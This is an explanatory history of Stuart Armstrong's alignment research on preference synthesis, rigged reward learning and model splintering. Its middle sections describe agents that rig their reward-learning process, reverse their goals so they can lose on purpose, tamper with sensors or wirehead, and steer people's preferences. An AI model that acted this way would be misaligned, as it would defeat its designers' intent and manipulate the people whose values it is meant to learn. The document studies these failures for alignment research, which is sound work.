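In the summer of 2019 Armstrong began to turn the agenda into mathematics through a series of short posts that he called toy model pieces. In the first, *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* (29 July), he set out a plan to use a simple algorithm as a stand-in for the human and carry it through every step to a finished U_H. He also changed the agenda's definition of a partial preference. The old definition compared two fixed values, such as a friend being present or absent, so it could not express "the more people smile, the better the world is", which covers any number of smiles. He revised the definition again in September.

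That month he also replaced the rule for combining preferences. *Toy model piece 5* considers someone with five preferences, each of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E. Under the old rule, each preference adds half a point to the better outcome and takes half a point from the worse one. A and B both score 1, although the person compared them directly and preferred A. B ties with A because it is preferred in more comparisons, and adding a preference for B over another outcome, F, would put B ahead.

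Under the new rule, a preference of weight w asks for a gap of w between the two outcomes. Since the requests conflict, Armstrong chooses the utility function U that misses them by the least overall. He calls the total miss the energy:

energy(U) = sum over preferences of w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

The weight appears twice because Armstrong thought that people who feel strongly that one thing is better than another usually also care strongly about getting the better one. He fixed B at 0 because only the differences between scores matter.

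| Outcome | Old rule: adding | New rule: least energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

Under the new rule, A ranks above B. But C has also moved above D, even though the person never compared them. Here the choice of formula determines a ranking that the person's preferences left open.

When no chain of comparisons connected two groups of outcomes, Armstrong gave both groups the same average score. A reader of *Toy model piece 5* asked why, and he answered that there was no information to tell the groups apart. This choice produced odd results within a month.

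### The sorting robot

Armstrong published *Full toy model for preference learning* on 16 October 2019. He had looked for an existing machine-learning agent with several overlapping, slightly contradictory models of its world, but found none that was transparent enough, so he invented one. His robot stands in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt, which brings in blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") and carries them out again if nobody picks them up. The robot has a thousand time steps to sort them. Armstrong imagined it as an intelligent agent with sloppy training. Its answers vary slightly with the wording of a question, so each of its preferences has an average weight and a spread.

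| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | None |
| Any belt position over the next one to the right | 1 | 1 |

These weights contradict each other. For rubes, the steps from the wrong bin to the floor and from the floor to the right bin add up to 24, but the direct comparison between the bins gives 20. If the floor scores 0, the right bin a and the wrong bin −a, the energy is:

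20 × (20 − 2a)² + 12 × (12 − a)² + 12 × (12 − a)²

This is smallest when a is about 10.46, which puts the two bins 20.9 apart. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. The robot's first utility function is therefore:

U = 10.46·V_r + 8.60·V_b + V_c

V_r adds 1 for a rube in the right bin and subtracts 1 for a rube in the wrong one, and V_b does the same for bleggs. V_c covers the conveyor belt. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor, so V_c gives both groups of outcomes the same average score. A blegg therefore scores +2 when it arrives on the belt and loses a point with each step, down to −2 when it leaves the room. Armstrong admitted that a common-sense score would start at 0 and only go down.

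The robot also has meta-preferences that go against these values. One, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter. The belt preferences have weights of 2 and 1, so this meta-preference removes both, and V_c disappears. Another, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike. It lowers every rube weight by 1 and raises every blegg weight by 1, and the formula then gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. Full equality would have required a weight of 1.5.

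A third meta-preference concerns the synthesis itself. The robot wants less weight on preferences that vary with the wording of the question. Giving them less weight would reduce the two figures to 9 and 8.40. Armstrong combines these lower figures with the earlier ones, using the weight of this wish and a default weight for the standard procedure. That default does not come from the robot's preferences, so the designers have to choose it.

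He also gave the robot an identity preference. In this example, a second robot works in the same room. Beforehand, the first robot does not mind which of them does the sorting, but partway through it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other. Armstrong represents this by applying the agenda's smooth minimum to twice the robot's own score and the sum of both scores. If the robot has 3 points and the other has 5, the smaller number is 6, and only the robot's own work can raise it. If the robot leads by 5 to 3, the smaller number is 8, and work by either robot counts equally. The robot may not foresee this preference, but the synthesis can still use it if the robot has a meta-preference for following its later views.

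Armstrong hoped the example would make the agenda easier to understand and criticise, and would show where it worked badly. On the last point, he suspected that "there may be a cleaner way of combining partial preference" than the one he had used, but he did not describe one. He had already replaced the combination rule once that autumn, so the arithmetic was still unsettled even in the part of the agenda where he had made the most progress.

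The example hardly covers the earlier steps. Armstrong assumed that the robot's symbols were already grounded. He also assumed that machine learning would group different wordings of the same question and ignore trivial preferences, such as one of weight 0.001 for some floor tiles over others. He wrote that this part would benefit most from a real machine-learning agent. A reader added that real people struggle to use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not notice. A model built from their answers would need other evidence to correct for this.

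Near the end, the robot encounters unfamiliar objects. A purple cube is more like a rube than a blegg, but the robot could ignore it, count it as a fraction of a rube or put it in one of the spare bins. Armstrong thought the choice would depend on how the machine-learning system extended its concepts, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron is harder to classify because its colour is exactly halfway between red and blue. This robot also associates rubes with sharp edges, so it leans towards classifying the icosahedron as a rube, though another robot might not.

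The robot then encounters objects that float, glow or change shape, along with a button that stops them from appearing. A robot that cares only about bins has no reason to press the button, because it loses nothing by ignoring the strange objects. A cautious robot that still has V_c might press it, since some of the objects might count as rubes and it loses 4.44 for each rube that leaves the room. So when the robot's meta-preference deleted this ugly term, it also removed the robot's only reason to be careful in a situation it did not understand. From August 2020, Armstrong mainly studied such failures of familiar concepts, which he called model splintering.

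### A shorter agenda about theory of mind

On 22 November 2019 Armstrong condensed the agenda into five statements. They begin with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. An AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do. People have one by instinct but can't easily explain it, so Armstrong expected that giving it to a machine would be very hard and that someone would have to do it deliberately. He based this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people find effortless are often the hardest to program. He suggested that one way to define a theory of mind is to look at how people internally value hypothetical actions and events.

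The last two statements concern the conflicts and gaps in people's preferences, especially in the exotic worlds that AI could create. Any way of resolving them would be contentious, so Armstrong wanted an explicit proposal for people to criticise. He left out the utility function, normalisation, the smooth minimum and V_H. He kept the first half of the agenda, which he had always considered more important, and a commitment to doing the second half somehow.

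A commenter thought the argument from Moravec's paradox was the weakest part because general-purpose learning had beaten hand-made methods at recognising pictures, a point the agenda's critic had already made. Armstrong was willing to believe that the same general-purpose methods could learn a human theory of mind from suitable data. This concession left researchers much less of the first half to build by hand. He added, however, that these methods would not settle what people want where their preferences are underdefined.

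### An AI that can influence what it learns

The agenda had set aside the danger that an AI might steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, a problem Armstrong had been working on for years. *Rigged reward learning*, written when he still called the problem "bias", describes a household robot with a switch that tells it whether to tidy or cook. Cooking earns more reward, so the robot sets the switch to cooking. He had defined a remedy by June 2017 in *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, and he explained both ideas again in April 2018 in *Reward function learning*, which the agenda links to. In May 2018 he added the example of a forum bot that earns reward when users enter the right password, and so has a motive to tell them the password (*Rigging is a form of wireheading*).

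The formal paper came in April 2020, with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind as co-authors. It belongs to this older line of work, and the agenda can't take credit for its main ideas. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability, based on the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. Suppose that the agent follows a policy π and has prior beliefs ξ about its environment. The reward function it should expect to end up with, on average, is:

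Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

The process is "unriggable" if this average is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. Otherwise it is "riggable", and the agent can push the result in a direction it likes. A stronger condition is that the process is "uninfluenceable", which means that the agent is only learning facts about its environment that its actions can't alter:

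P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Here μ is a possible environment, and η is a fixed rule that links environments to reward functions. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

In the paper's example, a child is choosing between banking, which has a reward of 10, and medicine, which has a reward of 1. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents are likely to say.

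| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Both parents would reveal the same fact |
| Each parent independently has an even chance of naming either career | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with either parent, but the answer can depend on which one the child asks |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Riggable | Choosing a parent means choosing a career |

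In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so lost 1 point whichever career was right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from medicine, even though asking her would then be worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy certain to do worse than an alternative on all of them.

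Unriggable processes can go wrong too. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays chess as white or black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it does, it has a one-half chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

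The main theorem is that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives the same probabilities of observations and the same expected reward function after every history. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this by imagining a ghost with its own opinion that possesses whichever parent the child asks. If each parent is equally likely to name either career, the child would see the same pattern with or without the ghost. With the ghost, asking would reveal a fact, namely what the ghost thinks. The two cases differ if the child finds a diary. A parent's diary would probably upset the even odds and make the original process riggable, whereas the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations equally for both parents.

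The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because the equivalent process has the same best policy, so the chess player would still reverse its goal. Armstrong had also warned in 2018 that an uninfluenceable process can learn the wrong thing. The rule "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a process that never learns anything.

The paper also gives a way to make any process uninfluenceable. An AI told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write in the envelope itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched the AI on, writing in the envelope doesn't change what it has to maximise.

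To test this, Armstrong and colleagues put the career choice on a grid of twelve squares. Money and a stethoscope lay on either side of the agent, the father was one square away and the mother two, and each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The agents learned by trial and error across 1,000 runs for each set-up. A standard agent accepted the answer of the first parent it asked, or stayed undecided if it asked neither. A counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother. The scores in the table are based on the mother's answer for both agents.

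| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

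In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward function is settled only once it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents, because either one's answer would commit it to medicine. These failures are clear, but how far the counterfactual agent outperforms the standard agent depends on the decision to treat the mother's answer as correct.

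The paper concludes that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which may require solving symbol grounding. The agenda fits this advice fairly well, since the answers someone would give to millions of hypothetical questions at a fixed moment are facts that an AI can't later change. But in a 2018 exchange under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong had argued that an AI can't simply avoid creating preferences when it asks questions, because people's existing preferences leave so much undecided. He saw no clear line between manipulating people and helping them sort out what they want.

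### What observation can reveal

By mid-2020, Armstrong had formulas for partial preferences, ways of combining them and some kinds of meta-preference, but he had applied them only to an imaginary robot. The grid experiments ran as code, but their agents chose between two reward functions that the researchers had written. None of this work extracted a partial preference from a person or a trained network, grounded a symbol or computed a V_H. When Armstrong (2020) advertised a talk to Oxford mathematicians in January 2020, one of his questions was still "how can you code all this?"

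In August 2020 Armstrong returned to the problem of identifying preferences. *Learning human preferences* borrows from system identification, the engineering practice of inferring how a system works from its behaviour. He credited the idea to Rebecca Gorman. He distinguished three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge lets you predict everything the agent will do. White-box knowledge also includes the algorithm inside it. Structured white-box knowledge adds what the parts of the algorithm mean, such as which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences.

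Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, but Armstrong thought favouring simple explanations worked well for choosing between them. This approach fails at the next stage, where someone has to label the parts of the algorithm. You could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. You could also shrink both parts to wires and assign everything else to the part that selects actions. That labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it needs fewer boundaries, and it is almost the same as the indifferent planner from the 2017 paper. Even a complete copy of someone's brain would therefore not solve the original problem.

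Armstrong concluded that people must still add normative assumptions explicitly. He now called them structural assumptions, because they could also cover beliefs. One such assumption is that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and another is that a red face and shouting indicate anger. With enough of these assumptions, only something that is clearly a preference would fit the label "preference". He had not given up the agenda's aim more than a year later, when he described working out human preferences as "my grand project at this time".

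In a companion post of 18 August, Armstrong asked how many such assumptions an AI would need. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the algorithm works out the rest. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong noted that racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem very different in kind, and that some biases may be closer to preferences than to other biases. A commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because biases often affect the two differently. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their choices than in their stated preferences. This approach would still require assumptions about which differences count as bias, but perhaps fewer.

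Another commenter doubted that the sensible labels were as hard to find as Armstrong feared. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, the commenter argued, it is much easier to describe what happens next if you know which goal each team wants to score in. An AI trying to predict people might therefore discover preferences for itself because they are useful. Armstrong replied that people find these labels natural because they already have a theory of mind, and an AI without one might not. But he accepted that the commenter could be right and thought the question worth investigating empirically.

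## August 2020: the move to model splintering

Later that month Armstrong published a long post about a different problem, which he called model splintering. An idea works in a simplified model of the world, but becomes ambiguous or stops working when a person or an AI moves to a better, though still imperfect, model. Armstrong had become convinced that most difficulties in AI safety followed this pattern.

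In one of his examples, Homer programs an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Most people in an honour culture would have felt that honour was a single, definite thing. The concept has since split into reputation, chastity, integrity, vengeance, credibility and more, and it is unclear which of these the AI should now increase. A Victorian AI told to "protect women" would have similar trouble. In middle-class Victorian England, you could infer a great deal about someone's legal rights and expected behaviour from the fact that they wore dresses, but you can infer much less from it now.

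Armstrong expected happiness to be next. Happy people today usually have friends, health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who they are. If an AI creates beings with only some of these, he thought people would have to choose whether to call them happy, because there would be no fact for them to discover. Some choices would still be clearly bad, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

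### Features, environments and probabilities

To study these changes, Armstrong needed a definition of "model" that covered Newton's laws, a causal diagram and whatever an AI has learned about the world. In all of these, if you know some facts, you can work out others, at least roughly. He wrote a model as:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features, the properties the model deals with. For a gas, these are pressure, volume, temperature and amount. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model works. Newtonian mechanics, for example, fails at extreme speeds and in extreme gravity, so its E excludes these. Q gives probabilities for some features given others, such as a gas's temperature given its pressure, volume and amount.

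The new definition does not require a list of every possible state of the world, which a commenter on the agenda had thought U_H would need. A reward function takes the features of the AI's current model as input, and the AI rewrites the function when those features change.

The features have no built-in meaning. In a technical companion post of 27 August, Armstrong notes that temperature and the frequency of light are formally the same, each a positive number with a label. Much of a feature's meaning comes from Q, which connects it to other features. This resembles the agenda's web of connotations, where the symbols that usually appear with a given symbol help to show what it refers to.

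A new model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} is a refinement of M if it covers every environment that M covers and is at least as good, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. A map q links environments in the new model to their counterparts in the old one. For example, the ideal gas laws treat all gases alike, while the more accurate van der Waals equations also depend on how much room the molecules take up. "A litre of gas" in the old model becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on in the new one, and q drops the extra feature and maps them all back to "a litre of gas". The new model can also include environments that have no counterpart in the old one.

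### Red cubes and blue eggs

A reward function R written for the old model needs a new version. Armstrong calls R\* a refactoring of R if it gives the same score wherever the old model applied:

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

He illustrated this with rubes and bleggs, which he had already used in his sorting robot example. He had borrowed them from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. Here rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are blue, furry eggs that glow. The old model includes only colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. The new model adds shape and glow.

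"Count the red objects" is a refactoring of this reward. So is "count the smooth objects", because every red object so far has been smooth. Any weighted sum of red, smooth, cube and dark also works if the weights add up to 1. Armstrong's oddest example is cube + 0.5·smooth + 0.5·dark − red, which subtracts a point for redness but still gives the right score to every object in training.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Weighted sum |
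|---|---|---|---|
| Rube: red, smooth, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg: blue, furry, glowing egg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furry, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The rules agree on rubes and bleggs but disagree on a red, furry cube, even if there is only one among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. The weighted sum gives a blue cube twice the score of a real rube. This rule would still work for an AI that could see only an object's colour, as long as the old pattern held. The AI would infer that a red object was also a smooth, dark cube, and so would calculate the right total.

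Armstrong says a refinement splinters a reward function if the function has more than one natural refactoring and they disagree in situations that could occur. Adding features does not always cause splintering. If the new model only distinguishes red rubes from reddish-purple ones, and every rube is still a smooth, dark cube, the refactorings still agree.

The word "natural" excludes rules such as "count every red object except this one". Without it, even an ordinary new rube would splinter the reward, because some rule would leave out that rube. Armstrong compared this to "grue", philosophers' made-up colour for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. He required natural refactorings to be simple and to match the old reward approximately, but he admitted that the definition contained "weaselly terms" and suggested measuring degrees of splintering. Simplicity also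 depends heavily on the model's features, such as whether it records temperature or the departure from a standard temperature.

In the 2017 paper, simplicity did not help to identify a person's values, because their exact opposites are almost equally simple. The task is easier in model splintering, because the AI already has a reward function that works in familiar cases and needs only to extend it. Splintering does not explain how to obtain that function from a person's behaviour or brain, so normative assumptions are still needed.

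The order of the steps matters too. Suppose that everything red in training was a cube, and the AI's model recorded only colour. If the AI moves into the wider world while still seeing only colour, it will count red objects, and will carry on doing so when it later learns about shape. But an AI that goes directly from the training data to the full model can see that the reward might have been for redness or for cubes. So Armstrong concluded that an AI should compare its current model with the one from training, even if it has revised the model many times since.

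### What an AI could do about it

Suppose an AI discovers that all the rubes in its training set contained palladium and all the bleggs contained vanadium, but that many objects elsewhere have the other metal. Neither the AI nor its human supervisor had considered metals during training, but the AI can see in hindsight that its reward has several natural extensions. That would be a good time to be cautious and to ask a person, since human feedback is slow and expensive. Armstrong had complained that existing designs for conservative AI systems have settings for how cautious to be but no good way of choosing them. He proposed making an AI more conservative the more its reward function splinters.

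He hoped the same approach would catch wireheading, in which an AI manipulates its own reward signal. If an AI's detectors always worked in training, "maximise the number of rubes" and "maximise the number of rube signals" were the same goal. Once the AI's model includes situations where the detectors are wrong, the two goals differ, and the AI can ask which one its designers meant.

Features that never varied in training are harder to deal with. An AI trained to distinguish happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with cheerful-looking robots, because nobody in the data was a robot and so nothing counted against it. Armstrong suggested scoring each environment e by log Q(e), which is very negative if e is unlikely by the standards of the training data. He then combined this with the training reward R_τ:

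(max R_τ − R_τ(e)) · log Q(e)

As written, this formula fails if the robots earn the maximum training reward, because the first factor is then zero and the penalty disappears, however unlikely the robots are. Armstrong offered it as one option among many and was more worried that it would be too strict. An AI that had to keep everything typical could not even let time pass beyond the training period.

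His answer was to let designers name features that may change. A medical AI trained on healthy people, for instance, could treat brain activity as essential and digestion as optional. He applied the same idea to Yudkowsky's story of someone who wishes for a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie should preserve the features that ordinarily go with being outside the house, such as being alive, breathing and free from pain, but it may let her get sooty. Someone still has to say which features matter, and Armstrong warned that each extra freedom also gives the AI another way to go wrong.

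### Why study the step between models?

Most earlier researchers started from a perfect model and studied how well a real system could approximate it. AIXI, for example, is a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. Armstrong thought researchers had neglected how one imperfect model relates to the next.

He pointed out that an ideal agent might not notice the changes that matter. If AIXI learned quantum mechanics, it would shift its confidence from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics. It makes adjustments like this after every observation, so nothing would prompt it to reconsider its goals after this one. One can always describe the change afterwards as ordinary updating of probabilities, but only after finding and including the missing feature, which was the hard part.

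People seem to manage these steps without an ideal. They start with strong moral intuitions about loosely defined things, learn that the world is more complicated, and adjust. Armstrong compared moral philosophers' thought experiments to adversarial examples, which are pictures designed to confuse image classifiers. In a September 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gave the example of "all men are created equal". Its writers did not intend votes for women, but he thought a fairly straight line could be traced from the phrase to women's suffrage. This shows that people can extend a moral concept a long way without disaster. It is weaker evidence that they extended it correctly, because we judge the outcome by the values that the process gave us. Armstrong acknowledged that extending a concept "well" relies on a concept that must itself extend to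 new situations.

Working step by step may also require solving fewer problems. If people remove the strangest objects from a conveyor belt, a sorting robot needs to handle only the ambiguous ones they miss. Similarly, people can leave the ethics of creating willing slaves unsettled as long as no one creates them. An ideal can be too narrow as well as too ambitious, since a supposedly complete list of possible worlds might leave out the real one, for example if some form of time travel turned out to be possible.

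The argument most relevant to the 2019 agenda is that AI systems fail in two ways. If an AI flips a Lego block over when someone wanted it on top of another block, the person can see the mistake and correct it. But more feedback will not help if the AI asks about a world so strange that people do not yet have a settled preference about it. In 2019 Armstrong had considered this second problem the only really hard one with human values, and splintering gave him a way to describe where it begins.

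But a series of reasonable steps can still lead to a terrible outcome, as in Armstrong's 2019 example of ever-growing compassion. Comparing each new model with the original training model provides some protection, just as the agenda tied every stage to a person's starting preferences. The comparison would only detect ambiguity, though, so the AI would have no reason to stop if a bad extension of a goal seemed to be the only natural one.

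### How much of the 2019 agenda survived?

In section 2.2 of the post, Armstrong argues that nobody has a moral system they could simply program into an AI. He concludes that "the whole idea of approximating an ideal is wrong". A year earlier, he had argued that an AI could safely act on V_H because V_H would approximate the ideal U_H.

There is little conflict if "ideal" means a true morality that people have yet to discover. U_H was never such a morality, since Armstrong meant to "create" it, as he wrote in *Toy model piece #1*. In 2020 he criticised several approaches for relying on an ideal, but most were other people's, including AIXI and some methods of learning rewards, and he did not mention the agenda.

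But the passage also covers ideals that people construct. Armstrong wrote that moral realists hope to discover the right system and non-realists hope to construct it, and that neither has a procedure anyone could implement. That description fits U_H fairly well, since no real machine could compute it.

Splintering also gives a more specific reason to doubt the 2019 argument, although Armstrong did not apply it to U_H in the post. In the 2019 argument, an AI would improve V_H by referring to the definition of U_H. That definition depends on concepts such as "preference", "manipulation" and a "short" question, which can splinter like any others. They might have several meanings, or none, for people with redesigned minds. An AI can't bring V_H closer to U_H in situations where U_H is no longer well defined.

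The two approaches conflict mainly over the order of the work. In 2019 Armstrong wanted to define a utility function for all possible worlds and then approximate it, whereas in 2020 he wanted to start with goals that work in familiar situations and extend them as needed. He did not give up utility functions entirely. In the AXRP interview, he said that the extended values should look, in retrospect, like those of an agent that had only been learning more about a fixed goal. Otherwise the agent would run into the inconsistencies that had made him want a utility function. But he also said that human values are clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined utility function. He thought that because there is no "true essence" of human value to aim for, theory could not show that alignment must succeed or that it must fail.

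Much of the new post has a counterpart in the agenda, which had already discussed how "natural" stops making sense in unfamiliar futures and described a sorting robot that encounters a purple icosahedron. The post also reused the agenda's smooth minimum. For broad moral aims such as "avoid slavery", Armstrong suggested that an AI in a very strange world should satisfy a smooth minimum of all the natural refactorings, so that it could not ignore any plausible meaning of "slavery".

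Section 6.10 of the post refers to the agenda directly. An AI needs some way of dealing with cases where a person's preferences have several plausible refactorings. Armstrong restated his method for synthesising preferences, which had been his whole project in 2019, as one possible way to do this within a larger project. He took it as a sign that automating this step "might not be impossible".

Armstrong revised the 2019 process on 8 April 2021 in *A possible preference algorithm*, calling the original "somewhat messy and ad hoc". He blamed this on having to sort preferences into simple formal categories that did not quite fit. In the new version, a partial preference is a number that measures how strongly someone prefers one value of a feature to another when certain background features are within a given range. For the filmgoer in the agenda, the feature might be a friend's presence and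 the background an ordinary evening at the cinema. The AI then looks for the reward function that best fits all these numbers, much as in *Toy model piece 5*.

Armstrong dropped most of the separate rules for identity and meta-preferences. The AI's reward function will be part of the future world, so people can have ordinary preferences about it. They can also have preferences about who they become and how far the AI should respect their later wishes. These terms are vague, and Armstrong left it to a future solution to model splintering to make them precise. When several people are involved, the AI adds up their preferences, and designers can give less weight to any that are hostile to others.

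This version is much simpler, but it gives the AI more influence over people. Armstrong suggested that if someone has inconsistent preferences and strongly wants to be consistent, the AI could keep them out of situations where the inconsistency would show, while pushing them towards consistent preferences that agree with the old ones in the world the AI has made. In the 2019 agenda, he had tried hard to stop an AI from shaping the preferences it was learning. Here the main protection is the person's own view of how they should change, which would not protect them much if it were vague. Armstrong liked the method's elegance but said it made him nervous that he had missed a serious flaw.

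By 2021, he had also acknowledged that the algorithm works only if someone can solve model splintering safely, though he thought any method of learning values probably needed this. In September of that year, *AI Safety Subprojects* (Armstrong, 2021) set out a series of small projects to clarify both model splintering and "learning the preferences of irrational agents". One project was to look for preferences in psychology papers.

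### Objections to the idea

Rohin Shah summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter in *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework*. He thought the approach could be fruitful for people who wanted to study generalisation more formally. He described splintering as what happens when one situation in a coarse model becomes several in a finer one. Armstrong approved the summary, but by his formal definitions such a change is only a refinement. The reward function splinters only if natural extensions of it disagree.

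A commenter objected that Armstrong had confused going "out of distribution", meaning beyond the kind of data a system trained on, with refining a model. An image classifier trained on black cats and white dogs might learn to tell them apart by colour. If it then sees a white cat, it has gone out of distribution but has not refined its model. The commenter wanted to keep the term "splintering" for changes that a learning system makes to itself, and added that most neural networks never change their set of features, only the numbers inside them.

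Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since what helps with one problem may help with the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. An engineer might avoid the first problem by controlling the system's surroundings or teaching it to notice unfamiliar data, but would avoid the second by changing how the system learns. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what an AI could do on its own once it suspected a problem, ideally without anyone switching it off.

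His formalism does include the white cat. In the companion post, he counts moving from a training environment to a wider test environment as a refinement, even if the features stay the same. "Black animal" and "cat" are then two natural extensions of the same training label, and they classify white cats differently. But this helps only if the AI represents the wider environment and checks for such differences, whereas an ordinary classifier would simply label the white cat a dog.

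The commenter also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would detect every dangerous situation. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree and would be only part of an automated process for handling these situations. The commenter preferred to avoid splintering by defining rewards only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the machine's moving parts, because the meanings of these signals stay fixed as the model improves. That would keep the reward well defined, but people usually care about what the sensors are supposed to measure, so an AI with such a reward could still have a motive to tamper with the sensors.

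Another reader questioned the preference for natural rules. A factory might keep one rube in a display case for visitors, and a sorting robot should leave it there. The right rule is then "sort every rube except this one", which is the kind of rule Armstrong wanted to exclude. The reader thought deferring to people might solve this, but only if the robot tracked enough features to detect that the rube in the case was special.

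In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raised a related difficulty. Suppose he wants his bank balance to be high. This preference could be extended to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both extensions fit everything he has done so far, but they become exact opposites once the blockchain reaches that length, so an AI cannot compromise between them. Armstrong agreed that compromise fails for directly opposed values and called compromise a placeholder for a better method. But he would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's words or behaviour hinted at it, as scientists ignore similar possibilities when they make predictions.

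Filan had also asked how an AI could tell a trivial new feature, such as a longer blockchain, from a vital one, such as everyone losing consciousness. Armstrong replied that people find the difference obvious, but they use human judgement to see it. An AI therefore needs some of that judgement to extend human values. Armstrong had made a similar point in 2017 about inferring those values.

Armstrong himself had a reservation about how broad the idea was. In August 2020 he warned that "cure-alls cure nothing", as he could connect almost every recent post he had read on AI safety to splintering.

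### The "Generalised models" sequence

Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, put the August 2020 post at the head of a short sequence on the mathematics, followed by four posts from 2021. He used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects together with the transformations between them, which it calls morphisms. Here the objects are models. A morphism is a relation r that links environments in an old model to environments in a new one, subject to two conditions:

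Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B))

A is any set of environments in the old model, and r(A) is the set of environments linked to it in the new one. Likewise, B is any set of environments in the new model, and r⁻¹(B) is the set linked to it in the old one. Armstrong pictured probability flowing along the links, with none gained or lost. For example, the old model might record only that a tank contains gas, while the new one gives an 80% chance of nitrogen and a 20% chance of oxygen. The conditions hold if r links both nitrogen and oxygen to "gas".

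If better evidence changes the chance of nitrogen to 70% and oxygen to 30%, and r links each gas to itself, the first condition fails because it requires 0.8 to be no more than 0.7. The conditions therefore allow a model to become more detailed, but do not easily allow it to correct a mistake. Later posts in the sequence introduced several looser kinds of "imperfect" morphism to try to address this.

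In June 2021 Armstrong proved that every proper morphism between two models has an underlying model, which contains the features of both and from which one can recover each of them. A morphism may have more than one underlying model. For example, if a day is equally likely to be clear or cloudy in one model and equally likely to be warm or cold in the other, and the morphism allows every combination, then the underlying model might make all clear days warm or might make temperature independent of cloud, because the morphism does not determine how the two are correlated.

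He also connected his models to Cartesian frames, an existing formalism that describes how an agent's choices and its environment together produce a world. In *Generalised models as a category*, he wrote that he was not "fully sold" on category theory but that it made him think carefully. He later said that his opinion of category theory had improved because the exercise had shown him how to use general relations to connect models.

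In May 2021 he presented the work at a summit on AI safety and applied category theory. According to Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, the event grew out of exchanges involving researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On one slide, he gave the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. This person's loyalties were strong, but they did not determine what the person should want once Croatia and Yugoslavia were on opposite sides.

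Armstrong assessed his own formalism in the same slides, *“Generalised” models*. He judged that it was universal, for some definitions of the word, and that it handled changes of environment well. But it did not integrate features properly into the category theory, and it did not integrate improvements to Q at all. As a result, he found transitions between models "not so easy to understand". This was a serious gap because the formalism was built to understand those transitions, most of which, according to the slides, consist of a refinement followed by an improvement.

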